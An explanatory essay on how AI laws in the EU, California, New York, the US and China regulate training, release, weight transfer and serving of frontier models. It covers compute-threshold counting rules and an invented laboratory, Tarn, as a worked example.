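# Training and serving under AI law: deploying a frontier model in one country that was trained in another

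## Training, serving and the four acts that laws regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write, program, translate and answer questions on most subjects. A handful of companies build these models and sell access to them nearly everywhere. A company may train a model in one country, keep a copy in a second and serve users in fifty others. Governments have been writing laws for these models since about 2024, when the European Union's AI Act entered into force, but they do not all regulate the same act. Some rules apply to building a model, others to offering it to outsiders, moving a copy across a border, or answering foreign customers. Anyone who wants to deploy a model lawfully, or to judge whether someone else did, has to work out which of these acts took place and where.

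### How developers make a model and run it

A large language model, the usual kind of frontier model, is a long calculation. A computer converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, or parameters, and produces a guess at the next fragment of text. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. Training sets the weights. The training software compares the model's guess with the fragment that actually came next in a passage, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this for trillions of fragments.

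Most of a model's general ability comes from the large pre-training run, a training session that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as the foundational run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and refinements after it.

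A model fresh from pre-training continues text well but doesn't follow instructions reliably, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of examples, which might be good answers or documents from one field, such as medicine. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers call these later steps post-training. The second International AI Safety Report, an expert review quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) in *AI Safety*, finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Post-training is awkward for lawyers because it can happen months later, on other computers and in another country, and is sometimes done by another company.

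Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers stored in a set of files. Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model and train it further. A developer that loses control of a copy cannot recall it.

Serving, which engineers call inference, is running the finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, so answering a question does not change the model. A single request takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service handles so many that it needs data centres of its own. If the company saves a conversation and later uses it as training data, that later use is training, and it may happen in a different place.

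Computation is training if it changes the model's weights, but training and serving are harder to tell apart inside a data centre. The same chips can do both. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce many attempts before the software changes any weights, so much of the work looks just like serving. Developers also run one model to generate synthetic training data for another. The International AI Safety Report includes allowing models to use more computing power among its post-training techniques. When a developer does this by letting a finished model work longer on each answer, the weights don't change, so the extra computation is serving even though the report lists it under post-training.

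### Why the two stages can sit in different countries

A model's weights are files that a developer can copy over a network or carry on disks. Users do not need a copy, because they can reach the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A developer can therefore train a model in one place and serve it from another. It may train where electricity and chips are plentiful and serve from the same building, or it may put copies near its customers so that answers arrive sooner.

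A foreign user gets the model in one of three ways. The developer can run the model in its home country, in which case requests and answers cross the border but the weights do not. It can install the weights on its own or rented servers abroad and answer requests from there (local deployment abroad). Or it can give the weights to one customer or release them for anyone to download. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), developers who download a model can run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and build it into their own applications, whereas customers of a closed service generally never receive the weights.

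Companies use all these routes. The leading US models are closed and reach customers through APIs, while anyone can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai also offers its models through US cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A customer in Ohio who uses a Chinese model may therefore be sending requests to China, to an American data centre, or to a machine in their own office. The law may differ in each case, even though the customer sees the same screen.

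### The four acts

A law can regulate the training of a model. This lets the authority get involved before the weights exist and before anyone can leak, steal or misuse them. California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to put safety and security protocols in place before they began training, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its successor, SB 53, left out the pre-training procedures, as ZwillGen notes. A state can inspect a data centre on its own soil, but a developer with a choice of countries can avoid such a law by building its next data centre elsewhere.

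Other laws apply at release, when a developer first makes the model available to people outside the company. Release is harder to move to another country than training, because a company that wants a country's customers has to offer the model to them. Release also comes late, when the weights already exist and the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

Transferring weights is a separate act from releasing a model, although people often confuse the two. A company can copy its weights to its own servers in another country without releasing the model, and it can release the model worldwide through an API without moving the weights.

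Running a service is the last of the four acts and the only continuous one. A rule on service can govern whom a company may serve, and it can take effect abruptly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could have access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions. The letter stopped people from using models that ran on someone else's computers, even though no weights had to be transferred for them to do so.

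Lawmakers in the main jurisdictions have chosen among these acts as follows.

- The European Union chose release. The AI Act binds a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether its seat is in the Union or elsewhere, and those words stand in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 that Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces.
- California chose release for one central duty: under SB 53, Mayer Brown (2025) explains, a developer must publish a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. Yet the statute defines the developers themselves by training, as people who have "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, in the wording that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes.
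- US federal export control covers the transfer of weights, through a rule of January 2025 that was still on the books in July 2026 although the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing it, and it now reaches service too, by letters like the one to Anthropic.
- China has proposed to control the transfer of weights and other core technology out of the country. The list is a draft, but exporters already have to register, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), who add that the scope of that duty remains unsettled.

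None of the four regimes requires a developer to get permission to train a model. Training still matters in all of them, mostly because the amount of computation, the data or the chips used help determine whether the rules on release or transfer cover the model. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before the large training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers specific to the most capable models. A company that plans to release a model in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission while it is still training the model on another continent.

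Because the regimes regulate different acts, one model can fall under four of them at once. Suppose a Chinese company trains a very large model at home, copies the weights to a rented data centre in the United States, and sells access from there to firms in San Francisco and Munich. Copying the weights is an export of technology under China's draft. The sale in San Francisco makes the model available to third parties, which is the act California's law regulates, and the sale in Munich is a supply on the EU market. If the company trained on US-designed chips and keeps the weights closed, the dormant American rule may also cover them, since on paper it extends to weights trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around US-origin AI chips.

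A company can also fall under none of them, for example if it trains a mid-sized model in a country without AI rules, keeps it there and uses it only for its own research. It has not released or transferred the model, or served it to anyone outside the company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market. A much larger model is a harder case, because training one is enough to meet California's definition of a frontier developer, which does not specify a location. California might still be unable to act against a company with no users, staff or property there.

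### Computers, companies and users

For any of these laws to apply, something has to connect the act to the territory. That connection may be the location of the computers, the company or the users. People who say that a model "is in" a country often mean one of these, while the law applies based on another.

The location of the computers matters most in China's draft. The Straits Times reports that installing a covered model overseas would count as an export even on infrastructure that the Chinese provider owns, though the provider might then qualify for an automatic licence. The installation would count as an export even though the company, and perhaps its customers, stayed the same.

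A company's ownership or location can matter legally even when no machine moves. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China's interim registration system requires a technology exporter to register a change in the owner or actual controller of domestic technology to a foreign entity. A sale of shares could therefore require registration even if the model's weights stay on the same disks. The company's location has a milder effect in the European Union, where a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market.

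European lawmakers rely on users in the Union to connect a model to their law, and the European Commission interprets this connection broadly. If a developer supplies its model only to a firm outside the Union, and that firm builds the model into a product it sells in the Union, the Commission regards the model itself as having reached the Union market. Its reason is that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act.

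US export control fits this scheme badly. The June letter depended on whether a user was a foreign person, which is more a matter of nationality or legal status than of location. The dormant rule on weights depends partly on where the chips came from. Someone who checks only the computers, the company and the users' addresses could miss both.

### Reporting duties and custody duties

These laws mostly impose two kinds of duty. Reporting duties require a company to tell an authority or the public about forthcoming very large models, how it has assessed the risks, and any serious incidents. Custody duties require whoever holds the weights to keep them secure and, in some countries, to register or obtain a licence before the weights go abroad.

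A reporting duty depends on the line between training and serving because the computation that counts as training helps determine who must report and how early. A developer that classifies training as serving may therefore report late or never. A custody duty depends on the same line because training creates or alters the weights that someone must guard, while serving determines where copies of them must be. A company that runs the model in its home country can serve users worldwide without sending a copy abroad.

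### An invented laboratory

An invented company, Tarn, makes the rules easier to test. Tarn has its seat in a country outside the European Union and the United States that has no rules on training AI models. It trained its model there and keeps the weights on its own servers in that country. It now wants users in the European Union and in California. The model has 500 billion parameters and is dense, which means that it uses all of them for each fragment of text, while many other large models use only a fraction of theirs.

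Tarn trained its model at home, where no law forbade training or set conditions on it, but offering the model in the Union creates duties that relate to that training. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out, Tarn must then have technical documentation that covers the development process, a policy for complying with Union copyright law, and a public summary of the content it trained on. These duties apply even if Tarn had not considered European customers when it trained the model. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, Tarn must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse, even if the country where that infrastructure stands has no law on the subject.

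As long as Tarn runs the model only on servers in its own country, the weights cross no border. That could change for ordinary commercial reasons. A bank in Frankfurt may refuse to send its documents abroad and ask for a copy of the model on its own machines, or Tarn may want to rent servers in Ireland because European users complain that the answers are slow. Either would add a transfer of weights to what had so far been only a release and a service. Before copying the weights, Tarn would have to find out what rules its own country, and possibly the country that supplied its chips, apply to the transfer.

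## Counting the compute that the law treats as training

Whether the heavier duties apply to Tarn depends on how much arithmetic it used to train its model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25.

Lawmakers like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it early, without testing the model. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so it combines both in one figure. The European Commission gives this as its reason for using compute in its July 2025 guidelines, but concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Developers also do a lot of computing beyond the training run itself, and the total depends on how much of it they have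 to include.

### The thresholds

In the European Union, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this threshold on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, most of which took between 10^23 and 6.5×10^23 operations to train. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft threshold was 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that models trained by universities and non-profits purely for research were not representative. The threshold is only an indication, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

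The AI Act itself sets the next threshold, 10^25. It presumes that a model above it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, which puts the model in the class with systemic risk. The provider can contest this, but must supply evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, so the provider of a model slightly above 10^25 should have a better case each year.

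California and New York use 10^26.

The European figure may change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the Commission amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a press report of an internal note. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not suspend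 or defer the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission does not appear to have revised its July 2025 counting rules, but it has reserved the right to amend or withdraw them. Its AI Office has since published questions and answers that partly cover compute thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A developer with a model near a threshold should check the Commission's website before relying on the 2025 text.

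### What the Commission counts

The counting rules are in an annex to the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The rules start from recital 111, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under recital 111, training compute includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and any other work "intended" to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The Commission generalizes this to all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

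Computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters always counts. This covers the pre-training run and all later training by the provider, whatever the technique.

The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples that the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

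A developer that builds a model from existing weights has to include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. This applies, for example, when it averages the weights of two models or starts a training run from an old model's weights instead of random numbers. If it merges two models that each took 6×10^24 operations to train, the merged model starts at 1.2×10^25 operations, which is over the systemic-risk threshold even though neither original model exceeded it.

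All of this applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a small company spends 8×10^22 operations on updating a model's parameters and another 4×10^22 on generating the training data. The total is above 10^23, but only the 8×10^22 counts, so the Commission's criterion suggests that the model is not general-purpose. A developer therefore needs to calculate a separate total for each European threshold.

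### What the Commission leaves out

Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is excluded only if the work is purely diagnostic and does nothing to improve the model. If a developer trains on the transcripts of a red-teaming exercise, the exercise is no longer purely diagnostic, and its compute would seem to count under the broad rule.

Compute spent on research doesn't count if the research improves the model only through what people learned from it. A team may spend months on small runs to find a more efficient training technique, and none of that compute goes into the total. Compute spent on a failed experiment in generating synthetic data doesn't count either. This is a little inconsistent with the rule on discarded samples, because a developer that generates 100 samples counts the compute for all of them if it discards 90, but counts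 none if it discards all 100 because the method didn't work.

The count excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell them from other data on the internet. The wording covers any publicly accessible synthetic data, whoever generated them. On a literal reading, a developer could therefore lower its own total by publishing synthetic data it produced. Few developers would want to give such data to competitors, but one just above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might consider it.

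The compute used to train auxiliary models is also excluded. One example is the separate reward model that developers often train in reinforcement learning to score the main model's attempts. The Commission does not mention the compute used to run the reward model, but each score helps determine how the main model's weights change, so that compute probably counts under the broad rule.

The last exclusion covers repeated calculations. To save memory, chips sometimes discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. A developer does not have to count the repeats.

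In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, called the parent. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the small model's total. The compute used to generate the parent's output does count, because that output is synthetic data, unless the developer publishes the data. Suppose Tarn has its 500-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and produces) and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes 2×10^24 operations and training the small model takes 2.4×10^23. The small model's total is 2.2×10^24, well below 10^25, although the parent's training compute is far above it. If Tarn had started from the large model's weights instead of its output, all of the large model's training compute would have counted.

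The annex explicitly excludes the parent's training compute from a distilled model's total, even if the two count as the same model. Some law firms give a different impression. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller or more efficient variants of a model still count as general-purpose if the larger variant met the test. That is right for some variants, such as quantised ones, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to its model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

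Some doubt remains about how to classify a small model that a provider distils from its own large one. The Commission lists distillation as one technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. Tarn's small model might therefore be below the threshold if only its own compute is counted, but still be treated as a later stage of the large model and share its classification. Tarn should ask the AI Office before relying on the lower figure.

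### Estimating the total

A provider may use any method that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and it has to document its assumptions. The European Commission describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips reached. If 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second run at 40% for 7 million seconds, or 81 days, they perform 8.4×10^25 operations. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The Commission applies the formula to a language model that needed 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and, assuming 50% utilisation, gets 6.5×10^23.

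The other method starts from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training a model takes about 6·P·D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. The forward pass, which processes each token, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about four more. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so serving it or using it to generate synthetic data takes about 2·P operations per token.

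The shortcut suits large dense models like Tarn's. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token performs fewer operations than the formula gives for its full size, so its developer has to calculate the actual number of operations in one pass. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the AI Act, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute and discusses the need for standardised methods. Under the guidelines, each operation counts in full even at lower precision, where chips can calculate faster.

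The 30% is a standard of accuracy for estimates and doesn't raise the threshold. A provider that reports 8×10^24 operations may have used 1.04×10^25, which passes the threshold. The Commission therefore asks providers whose estimates are below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

### California and New York

California's much shorter definition of a frontier model covers any foundation model (the state's term for a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the statute's text at Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore has to add the compute from each later round of training to a running total. A company that has begun training a model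 is already a frontier developer if it intends to use enough compute to pass 10^26 operations.

The definition lists no exclusions and gives no formula or margin of error. It also does not mention synthetic data, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the compute used to generate it counts. Generating data for a training run is arguably "computing for the original training run", and the word "include" suggests that the list of later steps is not complete. But generating text changes no weights, and the legislature named the additions it wanted without including this one, although the European recital had named it a year earlier. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, a careful developer would calculate its total both with and without that compute.

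New York's law now has the same test. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made from one of these by knowledge distillation, which A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the cost test and the rule on distillation. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives a definition that matches California's almost word for word,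 so the same doubt about synthetic data applies in both states.

The change makes a large difference for small models. Under New York's original wording, a model with a few billion parameters could have counted as a frontier model because of the model it was distilled from. Now its developer counts the computing power used to train the small model itself.

California once considered a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have produced a new covered model, while using fewer would have produced a derivative of the original, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). From 2027, a new state body would have set both this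 threshold and the one for covered models. The law that California later passed instead adds fine-tuning to the developer's running total, so a small round of fine-tuning can push a model past 10^26 operations if it is already close.

### Tarn's total

Tarn pre-trained its 500-billion-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens. It then trained the model further, using as much compute as pre-training on another 4 trillion tokens would have. Tarn also had a model of the same size generate 5 trillion tokens of text for the training data, and has kept that text private.

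| Computation | Operations | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 | Counts towards California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 28 trillion tokens at 6·P | 8.4×10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Later training | 1.2×10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating 5 trillion synthetic tokens at 2·P | 0.5×10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| Total without synthetic data | 9.6×10^25 | | |
| Total with synthetic data | 1.01×10^26 | | |
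| Serving 1 trillion tokens at 2·P | 0.1×10^25 a day | No | No |

Tarn clearly exceeds the European threshold of 10^25. Pre-training alone used more than eight times that much compute, and neither the synthetic data nor a 30% error could bring the total below the threshold. Tarn's provider would have little hope of contesting the classification on compute grounds, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

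In California, Tarn is a frontier developer only if generating synthetic data counts as training compute. The disputed item is only 5% of the total, much smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows. With that margin, an estimate of 9.6×10^25 could mean anything from 6.7×10^25 to 1.25×10^26. Tarn therefore needs better records for California than for the European Union, even though its legal obligations in the Union are more demanding.

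The two filings could also look inconsistent even if both were correct. The Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits, so Tarn would report 1.0×10^26 operations to it while perhaps telling California that it had stayed below 10^26. Tarn would need a breakdown like the one above, with the assumptions behind each line, to explain the difference.

Complying with California's rules from the start is safer. Tarn is likely to cross the compute threshold soon anyway, because even a modest update would add the remaining 0.4×10^25 operations.

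### Answers that become training data

Reinforcement learning mixes generation and training, so the choice of what to count can change the total by several times. Suppose Tarn's model writes ten attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. Writing them takes 10^17 operations. If the training software then updates the weights on the best attempt alone, the update takes another 3×10^16. Generation makes up more than three-quarters of the total, and a developer that put only the tokens it trained on into 6·P·D would leave all of that generation out.

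These attempts closely fit the rule on synthetic data in the Commission's annex, though the annex doesn't mention them by name. The model generates them in private, the developer uses them to improve the model, and the failures are as necessary as the successes. They should therefore count towards the 10^25 threshold. They probably count in California as well, because the definition there expressly includes computing for reinforcement learning, and generating attempts is a large part of that computing.

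California's law would almost certainly cover the 5 trillion tokens if Tarn's model had written them as attempts during reinforcement learning. Because Tarn instead generated them beforehand and stored them, it is unclear whether the law covers them, even though the chips would have done the same work either way.

Learning from live use is harder to classify. Tarn's model processes a trillion tokens a day answering customers, and Tarn may later train on some of those conversations, which would clearly count. Training on two days of conversations would add 0.6×10^25 operations and bring Tarn's total to 1.02×10^26, past California's threshold without any synthetic data.

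It is less clear whether the computation that produced the original answers also counts. Read literally, the Commission's annex seems to include it, since the answers are private text from a model and the developer has trained on them. But Recital 111 covers activities "intended" to enhance the model, and Tarn ran the model on those days to serve its customers. The recital's test of purpose gives the more sensible result, because under the literal reading ordinary service would become training months later if someone decided to keep the logs. The answer would be different if Tarn ran the service partly to collect training data, for example by offering it free to users who agreed to let Tarn train on their conversations.

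Some systems might update their weights continuously while they serve people. Every update would then be training under both laws, so the provider would need to keep counting the compute used for updates for as long as the service ran.

### Updates after release

The words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 make it unclear whether compute used to update a model after release counts toward the threshold. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 9×10^24 operations and uses another 2×10^24 on updates over the following year. If counting stops at deployment, the model stays below the threshold permanently, but if counting continues, the total reaches 1.1×10^25 and the model enters the systemic-risk class while people are already using it.

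The European Commission clearly expects providers to keep counting. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider, before or after the model reaches the market. Providers below the threshold must monitor their compute throughout that life so that they know if and when they pass it. Article 51, the operative rule, refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training and sets no end date. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it would be a weak basis for adding a time limit.

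One can also reconcile the two texts by treating an update as work done "prior to deployment" of the updated version. This reading works well for a provider that releases a new version every few months, but not for a system that learns continuously, which has no separate release for each change. It also leaves open whether a company deploys a model when its own staff start using it, which may be long before any customer does. Until the Court of Justice rules, a provider that stops counting compute on release day is taking a considerable risk.

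California's wording avoids the problem because it covers "any subsequent" fine-tuning and sets no time limit. These rules concern a developer's work on its own model. When a different company modifies a model in Europe, it normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

### Computation at answer time

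Tarn's service performs 10^24 operations a day. After about 101 days, serving has used as much compute as all of the model's training, including synthetic data, but none of it counts towards any of the three thresholds. This exclusion is easy to defend for ordinary service, which doesn't change the weights or make the model more capable.

The defence is weaker when a developer uses computation at answer time to get better results. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, trying several approaches and checking the results. On some tasks, a model does much better when it writes a million tokens of working than when it answers in a thousand. For Tarn's model, the longer answer takes 10^18 operations and the shorter one 10^15, and both are negligible beside 10^26.

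This gives critics of training thresholds a serious objection. A threshold is meant to identify models by what they can do, but a model trained with 8×10^24 operations may match one trained with 2×10^25 if it uses more compute to answer. The smaller model would then escape the presumption of systemic risk, and the count of training operations would not show the mistake. The second International AI Safety Report found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, which gives the objection some empirical support. Bertuzzi reported nearly the opposite complaint in April, that a threshold from 2023 would soon cover tens of models. Both could be true, because the threshold may include models that are no longer exceptional and miss a smaller one that becomes exceptional when it runs for longer.

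A model has to learn to use the extra time. Developers teach models to work through long problems largely by reinforcement learning, and the computation for that training counts toward the thresholds, including what the model uses to generate its attempts. If a developer trains a model on its own long answers so that it reaches the same results more quickly, the Commission's rules also count the computation used to produce those answers. The thresholds therefore cover some of the shift, but only the part that happens in training.

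There is also no obvious way to count computation at answer time. The total across all serving would mostly reflect how much a model is used. A model with 10 billion parameters that processes 50 trillion tokens a day uses 10^24 operations daily, as many as Tarn's much larger model, but that doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous. Counting the computation behind a single answer makes more sense, but the developer doesn't always control it, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it for as long as they like. Developers at least know a model's training compute before release, and it doesn't depend on what customers do later.

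These replies are good reasons to keep a training threshold, but they don't show that it is enough on its own. European law also lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can add benchmarks to this test by delegated act. A benchmark score can reflect what a model achieves when it has plenty of time to answer. How much this helps depends on whether the Commission uses the power, and LexisNexis lists the criteria for systemic risk among the work the Commission gave lower priority in 2026. California's definition of a frontier model has no such alternative, so it excludes any model that stays below 10^26 operations in training, however well the model performs and however much computation goes into each answer.

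## Deciding whether a model has been released

Tarn's model used enough training compute to fall in the European class with systemic risk, but the duties of that class bind Tarn only if it places the model on the Union market. California requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it is about to deploy a new model. Both laws therefore depend on release, but they define it differently. A chatbot that anyone can open counts as released under both definitions. The definitions differ or are unclear when a developer lends a model to a few partners or keeps it for its own staff, and developers often keep their most capable models to themselves for a while.

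### The European definitions

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the relevant definitions unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current wording. A provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

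A company can supply a model without handing over a copy. Recital 97 lists APIs, downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market, so Tarn would be supplying its model even if people could only use it by sending questions to Tarn's servers. This applies wherever the company and its servers are located.

The term "commercial activity" covers more than one might expect. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, to interpret it. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which can include a non-profit that regularly supplies them. A free trial of Tarn's model would easily qualify.

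A developer places each model on the market only once. The European Commission counts a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, so Tarn's later versions would normally share the status of the first version it offered in the Union. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, and the test would apply again.

The Act has a second concept, "putting into service", which applies to AI systems. A system is the working product built around a model, with an interface and often tools and permissions to act. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it to a user for first use or "for own use in the Union". Lawmakers did not extend this concept to models, and much of the dispute about internal use comes from that omission.

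### The Commission's nine examples

The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. In four, the customer can obtain a copy because the developer puts the model in a software library, uploads it to a public repository, delivers a physical copy or copies it onto the customer's machines. In four others, people typically use the model over a network, through an API, a cloud computing service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app.

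Any one of these is enough. If Tarn sells API access to a single firm in Munich, it has placed its model on the market, even though the weights stay in Tarn's own country. If it then delivers a copy to the bank in Frankfurt, that is not a second release under the AI Act. The Commission gives uploading a model for download as an example of placing it on the market, so a model can be on the market before anyone in the Union has downloaded it. A model offered through an API is presumably on the market from the day customers in the Union can sign up.

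In the ninth example, the developer uses the model only in-house, but either a product or service for outside customers depends on that use, or the use affects people's rights in the Union. The example comes from recital 97, which exempts a company's own model from the duties on models when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to such a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission treats any other internal use as placing the model on the market.

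Suppose Tarn has a second, larger model that it never sells. If Tarn uses this model to check every answer before a European customer sees it, the service probably depends on the model, and the Commission would regard the model as on the market. If Tarn uses it to screen job applicants from Spain, it affects their rights. Using it to summarise meeting minutes would neither make the service depend on it nor affect people's rights.

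An internal coding agent, which writes and tests software for Tarn's engineers, is harder to classify. At first the engineers could keep the European service running without it. After a year they might no longer be able to, and the agent would then arguably have become essential even though Tarn had done nothing it could call a release. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

### Research and testing before release

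Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity regarding a model before the developer places it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes a model from the definition of a general-purpose model while the developer uses it for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

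If a developer releases a model, its duties can extend to earlier work that was exempt. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly, as Pistillo notes. The provider of a comparable model today would have to address systemic risks across the model's whole lifecycle, including such months. Developers that signed the Commission-approved Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the duties on models, have also promised to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

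Outside evaluation fits the exemption fairly well. Suppose Tarn gives an institute in Paris access to a model before release so that the institute can look for dangerous abilities. Tarn has literally supplied the model to someone in the Union, but the institute is testing it. Providers must evaluate models with systemic risk, and it would be odd if commissioning a pre-release evaluation counted as releasing the model.

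A closed test with commercial partners is more doubtful. If five firms in Munich use the model in their ordinary business for two months, Tarn has supplied it for use, even if the contract calls it a "beta". The definitions set no minimum number of customers and do not require an offer to the public. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption. Tarn would have a better argument if the firms worked only on sample tasks and reported faults.

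### California's definition of deploy

In California, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the text on Counsel Stack. The definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

This test depends on who gets access and why. It does not require commercial activity, and it does not mention a market or California. If Tarn offers its model only to customers in Japan, it has deployed the model under the statute, although the same offer would not be a release under the European definition.

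The exclusion covers the Paris institute, which has access only for evaluation. It probably also covers contractors who write examples for fine-tuning. Partner tests are harder to classify, since a developer may want feedback while its partners want to get their work done. The statute does not specify whose purpose counts. Useful evidence would include whether the partners pay, whether they rely on the output and whether they owe the developer a report.

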